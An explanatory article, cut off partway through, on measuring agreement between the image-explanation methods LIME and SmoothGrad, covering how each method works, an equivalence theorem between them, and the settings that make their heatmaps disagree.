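# Consensus scores: measuring agreement between explanation methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad

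## LIME, SmoothGrad and the two meanings of a consensus score

A consensus score measures how similar two explanations of a machine-learning model are. The explanations are usually heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that counted towards the label a classifier gave it. Different methods often produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. LIME and SmoothGrad are two of the most popular methods, and they work in quite different ways.

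Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, gave Google's Inception network a picture of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The network ranked "electric guitar" first with probability 0.32, then "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. The probabilities alone don't explain why "electric guitar" came first. An *attribution* (or feature attribution) is an attempt to explain an output with a list of numbers $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per input feature, where each number gives how much that feature counted towards the output. A feature can be a pixel, a patch of pixels or, for text, a word. LIME put the weight for "electric guitar" on the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand, since both kinds of guitar have one.

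This is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that one computes it for a trained model without changing the model. It is also local, meaning that it concerns one prediction on one input. The fretboard may not matter to the model's prediction for the next photograph.

An attribution can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attribution mostly means how well it matches the evidence a person would point to.

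A faithful explanation can look less sensible than an unfaithful one, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. If it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, a faithful attribution has to put its weight on the snow. A heatmap that highlighted the animal's face would look much more sensible but would be wrong. The faithful explanation was also the useful one here. Of 27 people, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards.

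Jacovi and Goldberg consider the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, which may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

### LIME, step by step

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It hides parts of the image at random, records what happens to the class score, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The software that most people run differs a little from the 2016 paper. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, wrote down the default image version exactly, and it goes like this:

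1. **Segment.** An algorithm (quickshift, by default) cuts the image into $d$ *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui's illustration has 72 of them, and around 100 is typical. The R version of LIME uses 50 by default, according to its manual, *Package 'lime'*.
2. **Mask.** For each new image, LIME tosses a fair coin for every patch. On heads the patch stays, and on tails LIME paints it over with the patch's own mean colour. The outcome is a vector $z_i$ of ones (visible) and zeros (masked). The default is 1,000 such images.
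3. **Record.** The classifier $f$ runs on each masked image $x_i$, and LIME stores the class score $y_i = f(x_i)$, for instance the probability of "electric guitar".
4. **Weight.** Each masked image gets a weight $\pi_i$, which is larger the closer the image is to the original.
5. **Fit.** LIME fits a linear model that predicts the scores $y_i$ from the vectors $z_i$.
6. **Read off.** The fitted model has one coefficient per patch, and those coefficients are the attribution. The usual picture highlights the five patches with the largest positive ones.

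Steps 4 and 5 in symbols:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2, \qquad \pi_i = e^{-8\,(1-\sqrt{v_i})^2}$$

$\beta$ holds the coefficients (plus an intercept, with a matching constant 1 in $z_i$), and $\lambda = 1$ sets a penalty on large coefficients that hardly matters with 1,000 samples and 100 patches. In the weight, $v_i$ is the share of patches still visible in image $i$, and $1-\sqrt{v_i}$ is the cosine distance between $z_i$ and the all-ones vector of the original image. The 8 is $1/(2 \cdot 0.25^2)$, where 0.25 is the default bandwidth, which sets how fast the weight drops.

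An image with a tenth of its patches masked gets a weight of 0.98, one with half masked gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths masked gets 0.02. But the coin tosses almost never produce the first or the last of these. With 72 patches, about 95% of the samples have between 28 and 44 masked, and their weights range only from about 0.68 down to 0.32. LIME is therefore less local than its name suggests, because the typical image it learns from has half of the picture missing.

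Garreau and Mardaoui derived a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. If all samples count equally, the coefficient of a patch is the average class score over images where the patch is visible, minus the average over images where it is masked. A positive coefficient therefore means that the patch raised the score.

LIME can give an important patch a small coefficient for two reasons, and both matter when comparing it with another method. First, the model may need several patches together. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if it finds all of $p$ particular patches, and 0 otherwise. Each patch then gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, so 0.5 for two patches and 0.25 for three. The detector depends completely on every one of them, but the coefficients shrink because random masking often hides at least one of the others. Second, the fill colour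 may look like what was there before, so masking changes little and the coefficient can be near zero. Clean snow painted over with its own mean colour still looks much like snow, so the wolf classifier's output might not change at all.

Ribeiro and colleagues originally painted the hidden patches grey and measured closeness by Euclidean distance between images. They selected $K$ patches with Lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero), then fitted weights for those alone, with $K = 10$ for the guitar picture. Each of these choices can change the attribution, so "the LIME explanation" of a prediction is LIME's explanation under certain settings. LIME cannot represent some model behaviour under any of these settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain because no pattern of visible and hidden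 patches can express sepia tone.

### SmoothGrad, step by step

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Galinkin (2022) points out in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that SmoothGrad also needs derivatives, which restricts it to differentiable models such as neural networks.

The starting point is the plain gradient. Let $S_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$. The derivative

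$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

has one entry for each pixel and colour channel, and each entry gives how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in that value. As heatmaps, these gradients tend to look like static, with bright specks scattered over the picture.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the specks come from the gradient jumping around over very small distances. To check, they took a photograph, added noise too faint for anyone to see, and moved gradually from the clean version to the noisy one while tracking the derivatives at a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives swung substantially. If the gradient at one exact point is that unstable, an average over nearby points should be more informative, and that average is the whole method. One adds random Gaussian noise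 to the image, computes the gradient of the class score at the noisy copy, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise, and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the image's value range worked well and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. The *Saliency Library*, a widely available implementation from Google's PAIR research group, defaults to 15% noise and 25 samples.

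That library also has a switch named "magnitude", which is on by default. MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, has the same switch and the same defaults. In MONAI's source code, the switch makes the program square each gradient before adding it to the total and take a square root at the end, which differs from the formula above. If a pixel's gradient is $+1$ on half of the noisy copies and $-1$ on the other half, the formula gives it zero, but the squared version gives it the same value as a pixel whose gradient is always $+1$. Two people can therefore both report "SmoothGrad" for the same prediction and have rather different maps, one with signs and one without.

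Dropping the signs makes sense for varied photographs, where the sign of a gradient depends on lighting and contrast as much as on evidence. For example, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients for "ball", and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, but they regarded the sign as meaningful on handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the usual dataset. They also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map nearly black.

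### What the two outputs have in common

The outputs of LIME and SmoothGrad seem at first to have little in common. LIME returns signed weights on a few dozen patches, up to a hundred or so. SmoothGrad returns a value for every pixel in every colour channel, or 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 colour image, and these are often magnitudes. A negative LIME weight marks a patch as evidence against the class, whereas a bright pixel in a SmoothGrad magnitude map shows only that the class score is sensitive to that pixel, not in which direction.

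The two methods also disturb the image differently. LIME removes whole patches, and SmoothGrad measures the response to tiny changes around slightly noisy copies. These can come apart when the score has saturated. Suppose the fretboard is so clearly visible that making it slightly clearer or fainter has no effect on "electric guitar". The gradient there is small, though the score might collapse if the fretboard disappeared. In such a case LIME and SmoothGrad would disagree without either of them having made a computational error. (The gap between them isn't unbridgeable: Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a variant of LIME for continuous inputs gives the same answer as SmoothGrad on average.)

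### Why compare methods at all

Researchers compare LIME with SmoothGrad because they have no record of what a deep network really used to check each method against. Such a check is possible for small models that people can read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Smilkov and colleagues had no such list for deep networks, so they assessed their maps by looking at them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis on explaining language models, Sun (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

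Human judgement can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, only whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, which is hard to dispute for models of this size. Comparing a heatmap with regions that human annotators marked, which Sun describes as a common proxy for plausibility, doesn't measure faithfulness either.

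Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly. In the most common test, they delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the model's confidence falls. But Sun notes that deletion can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, so confidence may drop because the input is unusual.

Anybody can check an explanation by comparing it with one from a second method. If LIME and SmoothGrad, which work differently, both mark the fretboard, that seems more reassuring than one heatmap alone, though how much more depends on whether the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. If SmoothGrad marks the dog instead, a user who was about to rely on either heatmap has a reason to stop. A numerical score of agreement at least fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness. They expect no explanation method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model,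 and they want researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees.

### Two scores with one name

"Consensus score" can mean two things. One is *method agreement*, the second opinion just described, in which two methods explain the same prediction of the same model and the score is the similarity of their attributions. The other comes from *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, in which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) explained many models with one method and scored each model by how similar its attribution was to the average. This is a *committee consensus score*, where the committee is the set of models.

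A small invented example shows the difference between the two meanings. We divide the photograph of the husky in the snow into three patches: animal, snow and trees. Three classifiers label the photograph, and we explain each classifier with both LIME and SmoothGrad, adding up SmoothGrad's pixel values within each patch so that the outputs are comparable. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that every attribution puts all of its weight on a single patch. We measure similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two attributions are proportional and 0 when they mark entirely different patches.

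| | LIME | SmoothGrad | Method agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | animal | animal | 1 |
| Model B | snow | snow | 1 |
| Model C | trees | trees | 1 |
| Committee consensus score of each model | 0.58 | 0.58 | |

Method agreement runs along a row. If $A_{m,k}$ is the attribution that method $k$ gives for model $m$, it is

$$\text{sim}(A_{m,\text{LIME}},\; A_{m,\text{SmoothGrad}}).$$

The committee consensus score runs down a column and compares one entry with the average over all $M$ models:

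$$\text{sim}\Big(A_{m,k},\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} A_{j,k}\Big).$$

In this grid the two methods agree perfectly about every model, but the models have little in common, so each committee score is only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. The reverse is also possible, so neither score can replace the other. If LIME marks the animal for all three models and SmoothGrad marks the snow for all three, every committee score is 1 and method agreement is 0 for every model.

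A low score also calls for a different reaction in each case. Along a row, it has to come from the methods, including their settings and random sampling, because the model stays fixed. Down a column, the method is fixed and the models change, so a low score may simply mean that the model does something unusual. If the snow-detecting wolf classifier were on a committee of models that rely on the animal, a perfectly faithful attribution would correctly give it a low committee score.

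The mix-up is easy to make because Li and colleagues used both LIME and SmoothGrad and discuss the "consistency" between the two. They compared committee scores and found that models that score high with LIME tend to score high with SmoothGrad too. That can be true even if the LIME and SmoothGrad heatmaps mark different parts of the photograph for every model.

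## When LIME and SmoothGrad should give the same answer

A low agreement score between LIME and SmoothGrad is surprising only if the two methods should agree. Agarwal and colleagues found a setting in which they must, which requires a simplified LIME called C-LIME (for "continuous"). C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, instead of hiding patches. It then fits a linear function to the model's outputs by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on every sample and no penalty on large coefficients.

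### The equivalence theorem

Let $f$ be the model's output, $x$ the input, and $a$ a noisy copy of $x$ from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The theorem is that

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]}_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \;=\; \underbrace{\arg\min_{w}\,\min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(a) - w^\top a - b)^2\big]}_{\text{C-LIME}} \;=\; \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

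The last term is the inverse covariance matrix times the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. Usually every feature gets independent noise of the same size, so $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ and the entry for feature $i$ is $\text{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$. This is large if the output tends to rise when noise pushes the feature up.

The C-LIME half of the proof uses the standard formula for a regression slope, covariance divided by variance. In several dimensions, setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives $\Sigma w = \text{cov}(a, f(a))$.

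The SmoothGrad half uses Stein's lemma, a fact about Gaussian distributions: $\text{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. With a single feature, this is integration by parts. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ around $x$ has the derivative $\varphi'(a) = -(a-x)\,\varphi(a)/\sigma^2$, and so

$$\text{cov}(a, f(a)) = \int (a-x)\, f(a)\, \varphi(a)\, da = -\sigma^2 \int f(a)\, \varphi'(a)\, da = \sigma^2 \int f'(a)\, \varphi(a)\, da = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[f'(a)].$$

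Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the regression slope on the left and SmoothGrad on the right.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for functions in general, but the integration by parts fails if $f$ jumps. The theorem still holds if $f$ only has kinks, so it covers ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover decision trees, because their output is piecewise constant. The derivative is zero wherever it exists, but a line fitted to the output can still have a nonzero slope.

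The theorem is about averages over infinitely many noisy copies. For finite samples, Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on how many copies are enough to come within a chosen error of those averages with a chosen probability. For SmoothGrad, the number grows with the square of the ratio between the model's largest gradient and the error, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. For C-LIME, it grows slightly faster than the number of features, and it rises when the noise is very small or very large.

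C-LIME needs more samples because each noisy copy gives it one number, the output, whereas SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every feature. Without a penalty, a linear fit is unique only if there are at least as many samples as coefficients. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that means at least 150,529 runs of the model. One way to reduce this number is to add the same random shift to all the pixels in a patch. The features are then a few dozen shifts, the theorem applies to them unchanged, and the derivative for each shift is the sum of the pixel derivatives in its patch.

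In practice the bounds are pessimistic, at least for small models. Agarwal and colleagues tested networks with ten nodes per hidden layer on three non-image datasets, including one on bankruptcies of Polish companies (15 features) and one on online shopping (11 features). About 100 samples were enough for the two attributions to converge on all three. Convergence was faster with less noise and slower for a deliberately undertrained network.

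### The same noise, or a different answer

The theorem requires both methods to use the same noise. A small function shows why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^3 + 5x_2, \qquad \text{at } x_1 = 1.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is always 5. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_1^2$, and its average over Gaussian noise around 1 is $3(1 + \sigma^2) = 3 + 3\sigma^2$, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. By the theorem, C-LIME gives the same two numbers.

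| Noise level $\sigma$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | $x_1$ |

The ranking flips at $\sigma \approx 0.82$. Both rankings are correct, because the cube is less steep than $5x_2$ close to $x_1 = 1$, but wide noise produces copies where $x_1$ is 2 or 3 and the cube is much steeper. C-LIME with wide noise therefore gives a different ranking from SmoothGrad with narrow noise, and so does SmoothGrad with wide noise.

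Published comparisons don't usually match the two methods in this way. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training models using explanations, is typical. It used SmoothGrad with 64 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.15, and LIME with about 32 superpixels. The 0.15 is in units of the normalised input, so it may not be the same amount of noise as the 15% of the value range in Google's library. The settings were chosen by looking at example maps, which is a sensible way to get readable pictures but doesn't make the two methods comparable.

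### What ordinary LIME changes

Ordinary LIME differs from C-LIME in several ways, and each of them can produce disagreement without any error in the code or the sampling.

**On/off masking.** The saturated fretboard of the previous section, which was so clear that small changes to it had no effect, has a simple mathematical counterpart:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad \text{at } (1, 1).$$

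Either feature alone brings the output to its maximum. The sum is 2, far above the cap, so small noise never changes the output and SmoothGrad's average gradient is practically 0 for both features. When LIME masks features to zero, the output is 1 if at least one feature is visible and 0 if neither is. The average output is 1 with $x_1$ visible and 0.5 with $x_1$ masked, so unweighted LIME gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.5. By symmetry, $x_2$ gets 0.5 too.

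Other reasonable procedures give still other numbers for the same function at the same point:

| Procedure | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.24 |
| Random masking, each feature visible with probability 0.5, equal weights | 0.50 |
| Random masking, each feature visible with probability 0.7, equal weights | 0.30 |
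| Random masking with LIME's default distance weights | 0.001 |
| Hide one feature and leave the other visible | 0 |
| Start with both hidden and reveal one | 1 |

The probability of 0.7 comes from *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that predict how authentic an image looks to people, which used it for LIME instead of the default 0.5. Even two studies that use LIME can therefore measure somewhat different things.

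Masking features with a fill colour can give a different answer from SmoothGrad even for a linear model, which has no curvature or saturation. For $f = 5x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.1, 1)$, SmoothGrad returns the slopes, 5 and 1. Masking each feature to zero returns the drop in output, 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order of the features.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved the general version. For a linear model with a weight $\lambda_u$ on each pixel, LIME gives patch $J$ the coefficient

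$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ the value that replaces it. They demonstrated this on a handwritten digit with a model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. One patch there was completely black, and so was the fill. It got a coefficient of zero although the model's weights on it were high.

By default, LIME fills a patch with the patch's own mean colour. If the model puts the same weight on every pixel in a patch, it responds only to the patch's average brightness. The fill leaves that average unchanged, so LIME gives the patch a weight of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. SmoothGrad would give every pixel in the patch its full weight.

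Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, make the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution. They trained a network on data in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and explained 1,000 test cases. SmoothGrad consistently gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ attributions close to 1, whatever the feature's value. This is the correct slope, but it doesn't measure how much the feature added to the prediction. They conclude that SmoothGrad is unsuitable for measuring individual contributions, and that much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they measure effects rather than from differences in quality.

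LIME's coefficients also depend on where the segmentation algorithm draws patch boundaries. A patch's coefficient drops from 1 to about 0.5 when a detector needs a second patch as well. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this happens even if only a tiny part of the detected shape lies in the second patch. Moving the boundary by a few pixels can therefore halve a coefficient without changing SmoothGrad's pixel values.

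**Distance weights.** In the table above, LIME's default weights reduce each feature's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.001. Only the sample with both features hidden shows their importance, and LIME treats it as so far from the original that it gets a weight of just 0.0003. This case is extreme because there are only two features. If they were two of 72 patches in an image, hiding both would barely increase the distance from the original, and each would keep a coefficient of about 0.49.

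**Regularisation.** Agarwal and colleagues also derived C-LIME with a ridge penalty, which LIME uses by default. The penalty changes the formula to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a))$. If the noise is the same for all features, the penalty shrinks all attributions by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, the ranking can change. For example, if the true slopes are 1 and 5, the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty turns the slopes into 0.91 and 0.45. Lasso, which the original LIME paper used to select features, has a more visible effect. If it keeps 10 of 72 patches, the other 62 get exactly zero, whereas SmoothGrad almost never gives exactly zero to a feature the model uses.

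### Explanations as local approximations

All of these differences fit into one framework. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an attribution as the weights of a simple function $g$, usually linear, that imitates the model around one input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the *neighbourhood*, the distribution of disturbances $\xi$ to the input, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on a disturbed input. They show that eight popular methods fit this formula and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Six of them are enough to see the pattern:

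| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | the model's gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | the model's gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | the model's outputs |
| LIME | random on/off masks, with more weight near the original | the model's outputs |
| Occlusion (hiding one region at a time) | masks of a single feature | the model's outputs |
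| Integrated gradients | the straight line between the input and a blank reference | the model's gradients |

A linear function has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, and the $w$ with the smallest average squared distance to the model's gradients is their mean, which is what SmoothGrad computes. By the equivalence theorem, matching gradients and matching outputs give the same weights under Gaussian noise. LIME and SmoothGrad differ in both loss and neighbourhood, but because the difference in loss alone does not change the weights, they disagree because of the difference in neighbourhood.

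Han and colleagues don't count LIME as true function approximation, because its linear model takes on/off switches as inputs, whereas the classifier takes pixel values. This difference is why masking and gradients could disagree even about a linear model, as described above.

Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that no explanation is best over every neighbourhood. Even if an attribution imitates the model well over one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst-case error of the best linear function over all inputs. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the bound is trivial, but for a deep network it can be large. The proof works by finding an input where the attribution does badly and building a neighbourhood that includes it. No user might care about that neighbourhood, so I wouldn't read the theorem as showing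 that all methods are equally good in practice.

The framework also indicates which gradient method should resemble LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged gradients along the straight line from the original image to a masked version with every patch filled in, multiplied them by the change in each pixel, and summed the results within each patch. For smooth models, these sums come close to LIME's coefficients. The match was almost perfect for a network with one hidden layer and much rougher for large image classifiers. Unlike SmoothGrad, this method takes the image all the way to the masked version.

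### Finding out why two maps disagree

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey with a reporting checklist, turn this way of thinking into a procedure for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same features.
2. Compare what each method treats as the absence of a feature, and which reference input (a black image, for example) it uses.
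3. Measure the approximation error of each method by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

The first check catches a common mismatch, in which people run LIME on the class probability and SmoothGrad on the raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The probability of "electric guitar" can fall because the score for "acoustic guitar" rose, so a pixel may matter for the probability of "electric guitar" but not for its score. The third check catches sampling noise, which is easy to mistake for a real difference when LIME has only 1,000 samples.

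The second check is the hardest to pass, because LIME represents absence with a fill colour, while SmoothGrad only makes small disturbances and doesn't represent absence. Taken strictly, the procedure would never let anyone report a substantive disagreement between ordinary LIME and SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey accept that kind of conclusion. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices, and otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model".

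A benchmark of flood maps shows how much one such choice can matter. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) trained a network to mark water in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from eleven floods. They then replaced one region at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. (This method is occlusion, but LIME also has to fill the patches it hides.) They varied the size and shape of the regions and tried five fills: the darkest value in the image, the average background value, a value typical of the region's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels in random order.

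The choice of fill could reverse the explanation. In one group of scenes, mostly with wide rivers, the average background fill made water count as evidence for the prediction and land as evidence against it. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed both signs for the same network and scenes. The results differed because the two fills change different things. The average fill paints water as land, which removes dark, smooth surfaces that the network relies on. Shuffling the pixels in open water leaves them about as dark as before, so it mainly tests whether their arrangement matters. Its effects were strongest along shorelines.

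Filling regions with the darkest value caused a different problem. Water looks dark in radar images, so the filled land looked like water, and land was scored as the most important part of nearly every scene. When Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions in order of these scores, the predictions held up through many deletions and collapsed only when the deletions reached the water, which suggests that the ranking was poor. But no fill did best in every kind of scene. The deletion test also needs a fill, and when they first tried random noise, the network treated the noisy regions as water.

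### Does the disagreement tell us anything about the model?

I think Sarpong and Commey are right to suspect a difference in settings first, but their principle is too strong. When C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise, they agree on average by the equivalence theorem, so any remaining disagreement is sampling error, which isn't about the model either. If only disagreement between methods that share every setting counted, disagreement would hardly ever be informative.

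Differences in settings can also reveal something about the model, because only some models are sensitive to the choice. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a gradient near 0 together with a masking coefficient of 0.5 is a sign of saturation, though neither value is enough to show it alone.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for methods that work by masking by separating two choices. The first is how a method fills in hidden features, which it can do with a fixed value, values from the data at large, or values that are realistic given the visible features. The second is how much of an *interaction* (an effect that depends on several features together) a method credits to each feature. A "pure" effect measures how the output changes when a feature is revealed while all others are hidden, and a "full" effect measures how it changes when the feature is hidden while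 all others are visible. A "partial" effect averages over the cases from one extreme to the other. In the saturated example, each feature has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of 0.5 and a full effect of 0.

Herbinger and colleagues proved that if two methods fill in features the same way, the difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. The example has one interaction. Its value is the output with both features visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither, or $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. This equals the gap between the full effect and the pure one. A model without interactions would have no gap. So this kind of disagreement comes from both the choice of method and the model, and its size reflects the model's interactions.

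The disagreement between pure and full effects can also be reduced by splitting the data, without changing either method. In one example, the model contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is either 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The pure effect of $X_1$ is 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel out, and the full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, both are $3x_1$. The GRANITE algorithm searches for such splits automatically. On hourly bicycle rentals, its splits included one between working days, when people cycle at rush hour, and days off, when they cycle in the afternoon. With a gradient-boosted tree model, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement, and three levels left 4%.

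GRANITE doesn't cover gradient methods, and the experiments used tabular data, not images, so nobody can yet break a LIME–SmoothGrad disagreement on a photograph into such parts. But the general lesson probably still applies. If the classifier were close to linear between the photograph and its masked versions, LIME and SmoothGrad would differ only through factors we can calculate, such as the fill colour.

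The other objection to the principle is that people usually open a heatmap to learn which parts of the image the model relied on, not the average derivative under 15% noise. Bright regions seem to mean "important" in both methods' heatmaps. Han and colleagues note that practitioners have no principled way to choose between disagreeing explanations and fall back on criteria such as personal preference. Telling these readers that the methods measure different things doesn't help them much. If SmoothGrad leaves the fretboard dark because the score has saturated, a reader may wrongly conclude that the network ignored the fretboard, even though SmoothGrad was computed correctly.

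I find this objection convincing as a point about use. It doesn't show that either method is broken, but it does mean a low consensus score is a good reason not to hand someone a single map labelled "what the model looked at". More specific labels would remove much of the apparent conflict, because "hiding these patches lowers the score" (LIME) and "small changes here move the score" (SmoothGrad) can both be true of the same photograph.

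## How to compute an agreement score for two explanations

An agreement score compares two lists of numbers. LIME and SmoothGrad don't produce comparable lists by default, so much of the work is making them comparable before computing the score. Both methods have to explain the same output, use the same features, and treat signs the same way.

### The class and the output

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* explains the predicted class rather than the true class, because a model in use comes without true labels. The predicted class is a sensible default for agreement scores too. It should come from the original image and stay the same for every noisy or masked copy. A program that looks up the top class again for each copy can mix explanations of "electric guitar" with explanations of "acoustic guitar".

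The output can be a probability or a *logit*, the raw class score $z_c$ that the network computes first. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \right).$$

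The term in brackets is a pixel's effect on the logit of class $c$ minus its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probability, even if its logit gradient is large.

This can change which region ranks first. In the guitar photograph, "electric guitar" had probability 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. Suppose a small change to the fretboard raises both guitar logits at a rate of 1, and a small change to the guitar's body raises only the "electric guitar" logit, at a rate of 0.7. The fretboard scores higher on the "electric guitar" logit, 1 to 0.7, but the body scores higher on the probability, with $0.32 \times (0.7 - 0.32 \times 0.7) = 0.15$ against the fretboard's $0.32 \times (1 - 0.56) = 0.14$.

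Lerma and Lucas mostly favour explaining the probability rather than the logit. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies from image to image, so two training runs could produce networks that give identical probabilities but very different logit maps. But the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain, so they recommend logits for methods that suffer from this. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuated significantly between the two. For an agreement score, using the same output for both methods matters more than which output is used. This is easy because LIME can fit its linear model to logits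 as readily as to probabilities.

### From pixels to patches

LIME gives one number per patch, while SmoothGrad gives one for each colour channel of each pixel. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares six explanation methods, including these two, but it does not compare patch-based methods with pixel-based ones on photographs, so it has no LIME–SmoothGrad score for images.

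It is better to *pool* SmoothGrad, which means combining its values within each LIME patch into one number, than to copy each LIME coefficient to all the pixels in its patch. Copying would leave a 224 by 224 image with perhaps 72 different values across 50,176 pixels, and nearly every comparison of ranks would involve ties.

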